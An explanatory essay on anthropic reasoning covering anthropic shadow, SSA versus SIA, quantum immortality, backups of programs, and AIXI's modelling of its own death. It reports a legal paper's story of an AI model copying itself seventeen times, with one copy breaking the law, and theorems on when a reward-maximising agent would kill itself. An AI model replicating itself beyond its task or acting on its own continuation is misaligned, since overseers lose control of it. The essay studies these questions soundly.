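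Among inhabited planets, 39% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the calm ones have had exactly one eruption. So if we already know that a planet is inhabited, learning that it had one eruption favours the dangerous hypothesis by about 4 to 1. But the fact that it is inhabited favours the calm hypothesis by 281 to 1. Thomas thinks that people who argue for the shadow neglect this base rate. This is like trusting a positive test for a disease without considering how rare the disease is.

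One eruption in 11 periods would favour the calm hypothesis by 72 to 1 even if eruptions were harmless. Their deadliness makes no difference, because the chance of surviving k eruptions is Q<sup>k</sup> however often eruptions happen. Once Jack knows how many there were, his survival is no further evidence about their rate. Thomas compares this to Jacob tossing a coin to find out whether it is biased, while his dog watches. The dog has a known chance of barking each time it sees heads, but it never barks. Jacob learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence once he has counted the heads.

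The general formula in Ćirković and colleagues' own paper has the same consequence. It allows for N occasions on which a disaster could happen, with an unknown chance α of a disaster each time and an unknown chance β that a disaster is fatal. If both have uniform priors, survivors who have counted k disasters should have credences proportional to

α<sup>k</sup>(1 − α)<sup>N−k</sup> × (1 − β)<sup>k</sup>.

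Survivors should estimate α, the chance of a disaster, as they would if the k disasters had been harmless events. Their survival changes only the estimate of β, the chance that a disaster is fatal. In the paper's example, disasters occurred on two of four occasions. Survivors should therefore put α at 1/2, the frequency they observed, and lower β from 1/2 to 1/4.

### Average records and individual beliefs

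The claim that survivors underestimate their risks is partly true. If we fix the chance of an eruption and look only at planets that are still inhabited, their records show fewer eruptions on average than that chance would predict. But what a survivor should believe depends on how dangerous planets with *her* record are.

Survivors still can't always treat the frequency they observe as the chance, especially if their record is short. Suppose there are many planets, with chances of an eruption per period spread evenly between 0 and 1. After 11 periods, the chance averages 8.5% across the inhabited planets, but the frequency in their records averages only 1%. Nine in ten inhabited planets have had no eruptions, and their inhabitants would be wrong to conclude that the chance is zero.

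Laplace's rule, which Anna used for her breathing set, corrects this by adding one to the number of eruptions and two to the number of periods. Its estimates average 8.5% across the inhabited planets, which is exactly right, even though the rule takes no account of survival. Philip Trammell, who discussed Thomas's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the problem to estimating the chance of rain in a place where it has never rained. Someone who assumes the chance is zero will underestimate it, even though past rain would not have prevented them from making the estimate.

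For long records, the correction hardly matters. People who find 100 eruptions in 1,100 periods should put the chance at 9.2% instead of 9.1%. If an event would certainly kill everyone and hasn't happened in 1,000 periods, they should estimate its chance at about 1 in 1,002. This contradicts the claim that we can't learn anything about such events from history.

Survival does bias our estimates of how safe *other* planets are. In the table, half the planets were dangerous at the start, but almost all the survivors live on calm ones, so they would be wrong to assume that most planets are as safe as theirs. This supports the part of Ćirković's 2007 paper about whether Earth's history is typical of habitable planets. Trammell likewise thinks we can infer from a long history of survival that our own planet is hospitable, but not that others are.

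### The view from Mars

Jack could never have found a fatal eruption in Earth's past, because he wouldn't have existed if there had been one. His case differs in this way from Jacob's, since Jacob's dog could have barked. Thomas argues that the difference doesn't matter, because Jill, the Martian who could have found such an eruption, should have the same credences about eruptions as Jack.

This doesn't settle what those credences should be. Thomas thinks Jack and Jill should match them to known chances, as in the Shooting Room, whereas someone who accepts the self-sampling assumption (SSA) may give more credence to a higher rate of eruptions because of the Doomsday argument. But that argument applies to Jill as much as to Jack, so the increase isn't an effect of the shadow.

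Thomas finds the same neglect of the base rate in the other two models. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humans became able to study their past, then ask what 200,000 years of survival adds. But humans could become scientists only by surviving long enough, and that is already evidence of a low extinction rate. The full evidence is that humanity has lasted 200,000 years and developed science within that time. Its probability is

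e<sup>−μt</sup> × F(t),

where F(t) is the chance that a species that has survived for t years has developed science by then. F(t) doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels when we compare different rates. The original limits of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000 therefore need no correction, even if science always takes exactly 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were right to trust their limits, but they didn't have to show that a fixed time was implausible.

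Tegmark and Bostrom similarly left out the fact that our region of space has survived for 13.7 billion years. When Thomas includes it, the probability of the evidence becomes proportional to e<sup>−13.7/τ</sup>, with τ in billions of years. This raises the lower limit on τ at the 5% level from 2.5 billion years to about 4.5 billion. If vacuum decay happened every 10,000 years on average, our region's chance of lasting this long would have been about 1 in 10<sup>595,000</sup>.

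The correction also matters for particle accelerators, which some people feared might set off vacuum decay. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions on the Earth and Moon for billions of years. Ćirković and colleagues say this shouldn't reassure us, since we couldn't have observed a disaster. If Thomas is right, the survival of the Earth and Moon is good evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom's more cautious method is also reassuring. Assuming that nature produces such collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, they put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion a year.

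### One world or many

*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (Taylor 2023) shows that SSA does not support the shadow if there is only one inhabited world. In its example, the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, and the two are equally likely at first. A billion people live before the Cold War and, if there is no extinction, another billion live after it. Under both SSA and the self-indication assumption (SIA), someone living after the Cold War should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1, the ratio of the two chances of survival (90% and 1%). The two assumptions agree because every history that is still possible contains two billion people.

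Taylor also passes on Michael Vassar's argument that a nuclear war would probably leave some people alive to rebuild, so if such wars were likely, most people might well live after at least one of them. Even someone who doesn't treat survival as evidence should then expect to find traces of an earlier war.

If there are many inhabited planets, the rules no longer agree. In an example of Trammell's, either every planet has a 1/2 chance of dying out after its first period or none has any risk, and the two hypotheses are equally likely at first. Planets that survive last for one more period. The table extends the example to larger numbers of planets and shows how confident someone should be in the dangerous hypothesis:

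| Rule | In the first period | In the second period |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| SSA, one planet | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| SSA, two planets | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| SSA, very many planets | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| SSA, very many planets, counting only people in the same period | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With many planets, survivors who use SSA remain somewhat more worried than those who use SIA. Tegmark and Bostrom's method resembles SSA with very many planets, because it asks how typical Earth's date of formation is among all planets with observers. This similarity defends their weaker limit better than the claim that survival is no evidence. But even with very many planets, survivors become less worried than they were before the danger, unless they exclude everyone in the other period from their reference class.

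Only the last row gives a complete anthropic shadow, in which survivors learn nothing. Crisford (2022) argues in *Against Anthropic Shadow* that this requires both a large number of inhabited planets and a reference class of people at the same point in history as us. It isn't clear what the "same point" would mean on another planet. It might be 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began or 100,000 years after its inhabitants developed language. This reference class also has the same fault as the one that contained only people in red coats, who could learn nothing from the colour of their coats. Trammell doubts that anyone would endorse such a rule after thinking it through.

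### Acting on the shadow

Another way to test the shadow is to see what happens to people who act on it. Crisford imagines a game of Russian roulette with two guns that look alike. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, survives the first shot and has to play again. If she could learn nothing from surviving, she would have no reason to prefer the gun she has. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for players who switch.

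In reply to Crisford, Jonas Moss defended the shadow by arguing that survivors should use only probabilities that take their existence as given. On that view, only the proportions among inhabited planets matter, so a record of one eruption in 11 periods would favour the dangerous hypothesis by 4 to 1. After considering the two guns, Moss agreed that it seems incoherent to take one's existence as given when learning but not when deciding what to do.

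Someone who believes in the shadow would also break her own plans. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be safe or to have a 1/2 chance of killing its user each time. Before every use, she writes down the chance that it will kill her, and a more accurate forecast earns more money for her children. Before the first use, she should write 1/4. She can also plan then what to write before the eighth use if she is still alive. She is 128 times as likely to survive seven uses of a safe machine as seven uses of a dangerous one, so her best plan is to write about 1/258. She should agree to this plan even if she believes in the shadow, since she hasn't survived anything yet. But if she then refuses to learn from surviving, she will still write 1/4 before the eighth use, a forecast she earlier judged to be bad.

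This argument works best for people who existed before the danger. Someone alive in 1945 could have planned what to conclude if humanity survived the Cold War, but nobody could have made such a plan before the eruptions of the distant past. For those eruptions, the case against the anthropic shadow depends on the comparison with Jill and on the choice between SSA and SIA.

### Could a lucky planet be fragile?

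Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the anthropic shadow but thinks that natural catastrophes probably still leave us millions of years. In his deliberately artificial example, a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core has an even chance of exploding and killing all life every 100 million years. Life would then have had about a 1 in 35 trillion chance of lasting 4.5 billion years, but it would still have an even chance of lasting another 100 million. Turchin worries more that a catastrophe may be long overdue and that people could set it off by accident, like a pin bursting an overinflated balloon. His main concern is that global warming could cross an unknown threshold and make the planet uninhabitable.

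SIA counts against this picture. If the reactor had an even chance of exploding every 200 million years instead, about 6 million times as many planets would reach Earth's age. Turchin replies that all habitable planets may share some minimum level of danger, in which case we couldn't be on a much safer one. If we knew this, we would have to conclude that Earth had been very lucky. But we would need evidence for it other than our survival, and Jill would draw the same conclusion from that evidence. Turchin cites Toby Tyrrell's 2020 computer models of Earth-like planets, which suggest that chance played a significant part in keeping Earth habitable.

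Something that has survived for a long time can still be close to failing. Suppose a balloon is equally likely to burst on any breath from the first to the hundredth. If it survives 60 breaths, the chance that it will burst on the next one has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 40. Anyone who knows how the balloon works should reach this conclusion, whether or not the burst would kill them. In a forum discussion of *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin compares Earth to a used car that has run 300,000 miles and may run many more, but would fall apart if someone tried a stunt in it. A commenter objects that fragility depends on why something survived, and gives the example of a tank that has come through a dozen battles. If every shell missed the tank, it may be as strong as ever, but if many hit it, the next one may destroy it.

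Turchin is right that surviving natural dangers doesn't show that we can safely do something new, but we don't need an anthropic shadow to explain why. We can't learn much from Earth's history about conditions that have never occurred on Earth. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their conclusions in the same way, and suspect that the dangers people create are greater than the natural ones. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk of it that year was more than four times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' highest limit for the yearly risk from all natural causes combined.

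## What changes if some copy of me is sure to survive?

In every case so far, a person who died left nobody who could continue as that person. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, somebody always does continue. A computer program with a backup may also have a more ordinary kind of successor.

### Many worlds

Quantum mechanics often predicts only the probabilities of results. A measurement of a particle might be equally likely to give "up" or "down", and before the measurement the equations describe the particle as a combination of the two. On the traditional view, measurement makes this combination collapse at random into a single result. The many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, leaves out the collapse. The combination instead spreads to the observer, so one version of her has seen "up" and another has seen "down". Physicists call these histories branches.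 Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, stresses that the splitting follows from the ordinary equations and isn't an assumption Everett added. Each branch has a weight, and under the Born rule these weights give the probabilities that physicists observe. A result with a 10% probability occurs in branches that have a tenth of the total weight.

In the 1980s Euan Squires, Hans Moravec and others asked what this would mean for someone whose life depended on a quantum event. Suppose Anna, through no choice of her own, is exposed to ten such events in a row. Each has an even chance of killing her instantly and otherwise leaves her unharmed. If there is only one world, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten. If many worlds is true, she is certain to survive in some branch, but that branch has only 1/1,024 of the weight.

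### Does survival confirm many worlds?

Tegmark thinks a survivor could rule out collapse with about 99.9% confidence. If there is a single world, Anna had a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving, whereas under many worlds some version of her was certain to survive. If she started out thinking the two theories were equally likely, she should now favour many worlds by 1,024 to 1.

The same reasoning would apply even if Anna were in no danger. Suppose the ten events only make a lamp flash red or green, and Anna writes down the sequence of colours. That exact sequence had a 1 in 1,024 chance in a single world, but under many worlds somebody was bound to see it. If that counts as evidence for many worlds, any list of ten colours favours many worlds by 1,024 to 1, and a longer list favours it even more. Results that are very improbable according to quantum mechanics would also favour many worlds, since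 somebody would be bound to see them. To be testable, many worlds has to predict that we will probably see what happens in the branches with most of the weight.

If Anna uses the weights, her survival is no evidence for or against many worlds. The branch where she survives has 1/1,024 of the weight under many worlds, and her chance of surviving in a single world was also 1/1,024, so the likelihood ratio is 1. David Papineau, a philosopher who defends many worlds, reaches the same conclusion. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (O'Brien, 2025) reports his argument that a survivor learns that *she* survived, and that many worlds makes this no more likely than any other theory does.

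Ben, the bystander, also learns nothing about which theory is true, because both give Anna a 1/1,024 chance of being seen to survive and a 1,023/1,024 chance of being seen to die. Tegmark accepts this, and calls it ironic that the survivor could convince herself but nobody else. But Ben knows everything that Anna knows about the ten events, so they should agree, like the prisoner and the bystander at the firing squad. If Anna survives, both should first suspect that the danger wasn't real.

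The anthropic rules give different answers depending on whom they count. The table treats a branch's weight as the number of people in it, and shows how strongly each rule favours many worlds:

| Rule | Surviving ten deadly events | Seeing ten particular colours |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has exactly my evidence | 1,024 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| SSA, people alive afterwards, if Anna is the only person | 1,024 to 1 | Even |
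| SSA, people alive afterwards, if there are only Anna and Ben | 2 to 1 | Even |
| SSA, people alive afterwards, if there are billions of others | Almost even | Even |
| SIA | Even | Even |

The first row is how full non-indexical conditioning works. The second is the best rule for reaching Tegmark's conclusion, because it treats survival as special without making every list of colours evidence for many worlds. But it works only if the reference class leaves out the time before the danger and Anna is the only person in the world. Adding just Ben reduces the ratio in favour of many worlds from 1,024:1 to about 2:1. Under many worlds, Ben is alive in all the branches and Anna in only 1/1,024 of them by weight, so people in her situation make up 1/1,025 of the class. In a single world, she has a 1/1,024 chance of surviving and would then be one of two people, which gives 1/2,048.

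Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, considers a realistic population of 10 billion people, 200 of whom each have an even chance of surviving a single event. About 100 survive. The probability of being one of those survivors is about 100 in 10 billion whether there is one world or many, so surviving is no evidence for either. Mallah allows an exception for someone who is the only observer ever to exist, survives many such events and then lives for a long time. We can check this by counting observer-moments. If Anna were the only observer and lived as long after the ten events as before them, her survival would favour many worlds by only 2 to 1. If she lived a thousand times as long afterwards, the ratio would be about 500 to 1.

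SIA gives even odds only if we count people by weight. If each branch instead contained a whole extra person, SIA would favour many worlds by 1,024 to 1 for both the deaths and the colours. Mallah points out that, if we count this way, ordinary quantum events would constantly multiply the versions of each person. Nearly all versions would then be very old, so we should be surprised to find ourselves young.

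O'Brien argues that anyone who accepts Papineau's argument that survival is not evidence must also stop using many universes to explain fine-tuning for life. Papineau's argument has the same form as Roger White's objection to that explanation, which is that many universes would explain why *some* universe is fine-tuned, but not why *this* one is.

SSA can avoid this. A single universe that doesn't permit life has no observers, but billions of people will still observe the world if Anna dies. So under SSA, fine-tuning can favour many histories even though Anna's survival doesn't. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* uses the existence of life in this way, and suggests Everett's branches as the many histories. SIA doesn't support that suggestion, because the branches divide a fixed total weight.

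O'Brien's second objection is that after the ten events there is no dead Anna who could have been "me", so learning "I am the survivor" seems like learning that the survivor is the survivor. O'Brien thinks Papineau can avoid this only by supposing that there were many Annas all along, exactly alike until their histories diverged, and that one of them was always going to be the survivor. But Anna could wonder beforehand whether she would be alive afterwards, just as the prisoner could before the volley, so she can treat the answer as news even if there was only one Anna at the start.

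All of this assumes that the weights can serve as probabilities even though every result happens. Papineau holds in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (2004) that many worlds accounts for probability better than the orthodox view does. Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue in *Against Many Worlds* that no approach to deriving the Born rule from many worlds can succeed. If they are right, many worlds fails to predict the results of ordinary experiments, and Tegmark's survivor couldn't make up for that failure by surviving ten events.

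### Should she have expected to survive?

Someone could agree that survival is no evidence for many worlds, yet think that if many worlds is true, we should all expect to survive whatever happens. David Lewis argued for the second claim in a 2001 lecture, *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?* He held that if there is no collapse, we should divide our expectations among future experiences in proportion to the weights of their branches. Being dead isn't an experience, so on his view we shouldn't expect it to any degree.

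Lewis found this terrible news. Suppose that an accident would kill someone in 90% of the branches by weight, injure them badly in 9% and leave them unharmed in 1%. If we leave out the deaths and rescale the rest, the person should expect a serious injury with 90% confidence. After two such accidents, their chance of having escaped injury both times would be only 1%. Illness and old age would do the same kind of damage. At the end of the lecture, Lewis said we should expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death" (quoted in Bruce, *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, 2004). He compared our fate to that of the Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels*, who grow old and infirm but can't die. He took this as a reason to hope that many worlds is false, though not as evidence that it is.

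Lewis's premise seems to be the weak point. Although we can't expect to experience being dead, we can expect our experiences to end. *Expecting Immortality* (2007), a blog post on the lecture, suggests this and asks whether our expectations can cover branches that contain no further experiences. If they couldn't, it would be hard to explain how anyone in a single world could expect to die, since being dead isn't an experience there either. O'Brien replies that the two cases differ because under many worlds somebody does continue the person's life.

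In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, Papineau answers a similar argument by another philosopher, Peter J. Lewis, about someone who must choose between an even chance of instant death and a risk of an unpleasant but nonlethal punishment. Peter Lewis thinks many worlds implies that they should choose the first, because their only successor will be unharmed. This follows if they should consider only what happens to their successors, but Papineau sees no reason to accept that rule. He thinks they should also consider the branches in which they have no successor, which are worse for them than branches in which they live happily. They should therefore risk the punishment even if many worlds is true, which is also the common-sense choice.

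Papineau thinks Peter Lewis may have been misled by what the survivor will believe. A survivor will be certain that she survived, but that doesn't entitle her to be certain beforehand that she will survive. Papineau calls this mistake premature renormalization. Anna would have made the same mistake if she had lowered her credence that the device was dangerous to 1/11 before switching it on.

Miller and Turchin, who take quantum immortality seriously, use a puzzle to show what happens to someone who is certain of surviving. Suppose Anna guesses a digit of π that she doesn't know, with a 1 in 10 chance of being right. She will live through the night only if her guess is right or seven quantum coins all land heads (a 1 in 128 chance). On 1,280 such nights with different digits, she would guess correctly on about 128 and live. She would guess wrongly on the other 1,152, and the coins would save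 her on about 9 of them. So if she wakes up, she should be 93% sure that her guess was right.

If she is certain that she will wake up, then by the reflection principle she should be 93% sure of her guess now, although she knows nothing about the digit. She could instead reason that the digit is the same in every branch, so her guess is still 90% likely to be wrong, in which case she will survive because of the coins. But then she is 90% confident that she will wake up after seven heads, and only about 7% of survivors do. Miller and Turchin consider stranger solutions, including that future survival can influence what we observe now. A simpler solution is for her to stop being certain that she will wake up. Her chance of waking up is about 10.7%, and 93% of that is 10%, which is how confident she should be in her guess tonight.

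Mallah argues that survival is not certain, because each event with an even chance of death halves the total weight of the surviving versions, and the survivors' branches gain nothing when the other versions die. Mallah imagines that the victims live for several more minutes, knowing what is coming. Nobody would then doubt that something terrible had happened. Making the deaths instant changes nothing for the survivors, so the outcome is no better for them. Mallah thinks people miss this because they imagine a consciousness that travels along one branch, chosen at random from only those that continue, though nothing in the theory works that way.

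He gives a similar example without quantum mechanics. In a large enough universe, many planets have a person exactly like Anna, all facing the same danger, and half of them die. Each of them is obviously in danger, and the survival of others doesn't protect her.

Mallah also argues that if we lived forever, nearly all our observer-moments would come after a normal lifespan, so we would be very unlikely to find ourselves at an ordinary age. This argument is persuasive under SSA but fails under SIA, because the number of observer-moments at our present age is the same whether or not we live forever.

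O'Brien's best defence of expecting to survive is that "What should I expect?" can mean either "What will happen?", in which case the usual weights apply, or "If I have successors, what will they experience?", in which case branches without successors are irrelevant. O'Brien compares the second question to asking what sort of home you could give a child if you had one. But you can't decide whether to have a child just by answering that question, and Anna can't decide whether a danger is worth facing just by knowing that all her successors will be alive. O'Brien replies that it may not be irrational to care only about the branches in which one is alive, and that neither physics nor decision theory settles what we should care about. That may be true, but it is a claim about values and doesn't reduce the danger to Anna.

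Even Tegmark doesn't believe in quantum immortality. Bruce reports that Tegmark thinks the argument requires three conditions: the outcome has to depend on a quantum event, death has to come before the person could become aware of that outcome, and there has to be practically no chance of injury instead. Vacuum decay might meet all three, but Tegmark says that most accidents and common causes of death don't. Dying is usually gradual, and he expects his own awareness to fade slowly as his brain cells fail.

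The argument gives nobody a reason to risk their life. If the weights are probabilities, the danger of dying is the same as in a single world, and the people left behind grieve in just as large a share of the branches. If Lewis was right, the person should expect to be badly hurt. Anyone who finds the idea appealing because they want to die should talk to someone they trust, a doctor or a crisis line.

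### Copies and backups

The question of what a copy's survival is worth arises even without many worlds. Bruce describes a scientist who secretly duplicated you yesterday, kept the duplicate in a laboratory for a few hours and then destroyed it. You might not be very worried, since you are still here. But the duplicate had all your memories, would have insisted that it was you, and would hardly have been comforted to hear that you were safe at home. If the scientist plans to do it again tonight, you may be afraid to open your eyes tomorrow even though a copy will survive, because only one of the two people who remember reading this will be that survivor.

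Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person after being copied. O'Brien describes three views. Derek Parfit holds that psychological continuity is what matters, and that all the copies have it equally. Theodore Sider holds that a person can truly say "I will be this one" and "I will be that one", even though neither copy is the other. David Lewis holds that two people existed from the start and shared a past. *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) instead uses Robert Nozick's idea that a person continues as whichever successor is closest to them. It argues that Lewis's fear of endless decline is really a problem about how to tell individuals apart.

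The question is practical for software. Suppose a program saves a backup at noon and then does something risky on a machine that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. As with Anna's breathing set, the chance of destruction is 1 in 10 if the machine is sound and 6 in 10 if it is faulty. If the running program is destroyed, an engineer starts the backup on another computer and tells it what happened.

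This program's evidence is no longer one-sided. If it keeps running, it should raise its credence that the machine is sound from 0.5 to 0.69. If the engineer has to start the backup, the backup should lower its credence to 0.14. These figures are the same as the light bulb's. They average out to 0.5, so the program satisfies the reflection principle if we treat the backup's credence as the program's own. The backup should reach 0.14 whether it is the same agent as the destroyed program or just a well-informed bystander with the same memories up to noon.

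What it should believe about its own future does depend on identity:

| What "I" refers to | Credence at noon in "I will be running tonight" |
|---|---|
| The process now running | 0.65 |
| Any process that continues from the noon memories | 1 |
| A process that also remembers this afternoon | 0.65 |

The program can be certain of all the physical facts about backups and still not know which row to use, because what will happen is the same in every row.

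The backup also differs from Anna's successors in other branches. It runs because the danger destroyed the original, so it replaces what was lost. Anna's successors would have existed anyway, and nothing replaces the versions of her who died. So someone who would be content to continue as a backup has no reason to be equally content with surviving only in other branches.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) address the same problem for legal purposes in *How to Count AIs*. In their opening story, an AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, other AI systems join in, and one of them breaks the law. The question is whether the assistant and its copies are one agent, because they started out identical, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. Counting models, running instances or conversations doesn't settle it, because copies may share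 one set of goals or work against each other. For deterrence, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib look for stable units with coherent goals, because a penalty that falls on a different agent won't deter the one that did the damage.

If we identify an agent by its goals, the noon backup is probably the same agent as the destroyed program, despite lacking the afternoon's memories. A backup from a year ago might not be, if the program's goals have changed since then. If we identify an agent by its memories, even the noon backup is incomplete. A program that cares only about finishing its task may lose very little when the engineer starts the backup, but one that made a discovery it cared about that afternoon would lose it.

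## Can an artificial agent's model of the world include its own death?

If a danger destroys a program that has a backup, an engineer can tell the backup what happened. A program without a backup can't learn about its destruction this way, so it can avoid being destroyed only if its model of the world already includes that possibility.

Theorists have studied this problem most closely for AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculations that define it. But the definition is exact, so we can prove theorems about what AIXI would do and what it would believe, including about its own death.

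### How AIXI works

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI's only aim is to collect as much reward as it can, with later rewards counting for less.

At first, AIXI doesn't know how its environment will respond to its actions. It considers every computer program that could be producing its percepts, including programs that only give probabilities for them. Simpler environments get a higher prior probability, and each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its prior. AIXI then conditionalizes on each percept and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

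Some of the programs stop producing percepts. One might print a hundred percepts and then run forever without printing another. AIXI can't simply leave such programs out, because no algorithm can identify all of them. (This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish.) AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call probabilities that may fall short in this way a semimeasure, and the shortfall is the semimeasure loss:

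L = 1 − Σ P(e | history, action),

where the sum runs over every possible next percept e.

For example, before Anna's first dive, her probabilities for what she will see next add up to 0.65, her chance of surviving. Her table no longer has a "dies" column, so her possible death appears only as the loss of 0.35. If she surfaces, the loss for her next dive is about 0.25.

### Death as a missing percept

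In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter propose interpreting semimeasure loss as the agent's probability of dying. AIXI chooses each action from a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, it can never act again. This definition is very general, because for any pattern of risks over time, there is a semimeasure that matches it.

We could instead model death as a state that the agent enters and can never leave, in which it receives the same percept at every step. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises reward behaves the same way in both models if the reward in the death state is 0. This is because the value of a plan is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the probability of receiving it, and a percept with a reward of 0 adds nothing to that sum, just like a percept that never arrives.

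So an agent can take account of its death without having an explicit concept of death. But the model also fixes the value of death at 0, although nobody chose that value. Normally, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which actions the agent prefers. When percepts can go missing, it can change them, because the number isn't added to the steps after death.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment in which a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8 and so on. Always taking the safe action is the better policy. Its expected total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. The expected total from always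 taking the risky action is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), which is 2/3, because the chance that the interaction is still going also halves at each step.

Now suppose we subtract 3 from every reward, so that the safe action pays −2 and the risky one −1:

| Rewards | Always safe | Always risky | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2, and 0 after death | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| −2 or −1, and 0 after death | −2 | −1/3 | Risky |
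| −2 or −1, and −3 after death | −2 | −7/3 | Safe |

In the second row, death becomes the agent's best outcome because it ends the negative rewards. In the third row, we add an explicit death state and lower its reward along with the others, which restores the original preference.

Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action offers a positive value, the agent will not take an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, the agent will take such an action when one is available. They tentatively suggest that designers could use this for safety by building an agent that destroys itself once it becomes capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

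### Why AIXI comes to believe that it is safe

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate its risk of death from experience. Suppose the real risk is 10% at each step. If we rescale the probabilities of the next percept at every step so that they add up to 1, we get a safe version of the environment, identical except that the agent never dies. AIXI gives this version some prior weight too, because describing it takes only a short extra instruction.

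Each percept AIXI receives shifts the odds towards the safe version. If the real environment had a loss of L at that step, the safe version made the percept more probable by a factor of 1/(1 − L), or about 1.11 for a 10% risk. Only a missing percept could shift the odds the other way, but AIXI could not update on it because it would be dead.

This is the Russian roulette player's problem, except that AIXI's prior comes from a formula. If the safe version takes 20 more bits to describe than the real one, AIXI starts with odds of about a million to one against the safe version. After surviving 132 steps, it will assign the safe version a slightly higher probability than the real one. As in the player's case, very few agents would last long enough to make this mistake.

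Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to 0, whatever the true risk is. Their proof takes the difference between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe version at each step, squares it, and adds up the expected squares over all time. The total can't exceed the natural logarithm of 2 times the length in bits of the safe version's shortest description. Because the total is finite, the expected squares must shrink towards zero, so AIXI's predictions approach those of the safe version. The safe version's probabilities add up to 1, so AIXI's loss, which is its estimated chance of dying, tends to 0.

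The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it applies only to lives that never end. With a constant 10% risk of death, the chance of living forever is zero. An endless life has a positive probability only if the risks shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and then the true risk also tends to 0 and AIXI is right. AIXI goes badly wrong only if it has been lucky for a long but finite time. That case still matters, because the more danger AIXI has survived, the less it behaves like an agent that knows the risk.

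AIXI can also keep believing in a danger that it avoids. Suppose it is at the top of a cliff, where stepping back is safe and jumping would kill it. If AIXI starts out believing that jumping is probably fatal, it will never jump. All the percepts it receives are equally likely whether or not jumping is fatal, so it learns nothing about the cliff from surviving. It becomes confident that it will survive, given what it is going to do, but never concludes that it can't die. It would have to take risks and survive them to become convinced that it is immortal.

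### Is the missing probability really a chance of death?

Wyeth and Hutter point out that a program that stops producing percepts may just be a bad predictor. Suppose a newspaper averages ten weather forecasts for tomorrow, and one forecaster sends nothing. The other nine forecasts carry only 90% of the weight, but nobody would conclude that there is a 10% chance of no weather. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death.

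*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) supports their doubts with a result about joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. In the paper's simplest environment, the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of picks, joint AIXI never settles into predicting the reward with confidence, because its probability for the correct reward keeps dropping below a fixed level less than 1. But if we rescale its probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, it does learn to predict the reward.

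The missing probability is therefore assigned to no percept at all, rather than to one with the wrong reward. If we read this loss as a probability of death, the agent keeps expecting to die even though the environment contains no danger and never ends. An adversary might choose these sequences of picks, and joint AIXI may never choose them itself. Still, the example shows that loss can come from a failure to predict.

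If the loss represents ignorance, we could remove it by always rescaling, as proposed by Ray Solomonoff, who invented this style of prediction. The agent would then ignore any program that has stopped making predictions. It could still believe in an explicit death state, but it would never expect its percepts to stop.

Wyeth and Hutter explore another approach, replacing a single probability distribution with a set of them, called a credal set. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.5 to a reward of 10 and 0.3 to a reward of 4, which leaves 0.2 unaccounted for. If the missing 0.2 is a chance of death, and death counts as 0, the expected reward is 5 + 1.2 = 6.2. If it instead reflects ignorance about which reward the agent will get, the right probability for the reward of 10 might be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, with the rest going to the reward of 4, so the expected reward is between 7 and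 8.2.

To get a single number, they use the Choquet integral. For rewards that are never negative, it adds up the probability of getting at least b over every value of b:

∫ P(reward ≥ b) db.

In the example, the agent is sure to get at least 4 and has at least a 0.5 probability of getting another 6, so the integral is 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. For semimeasures like AIXI's, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected value in the credal set, so an agent that uses it plans for the worst case.

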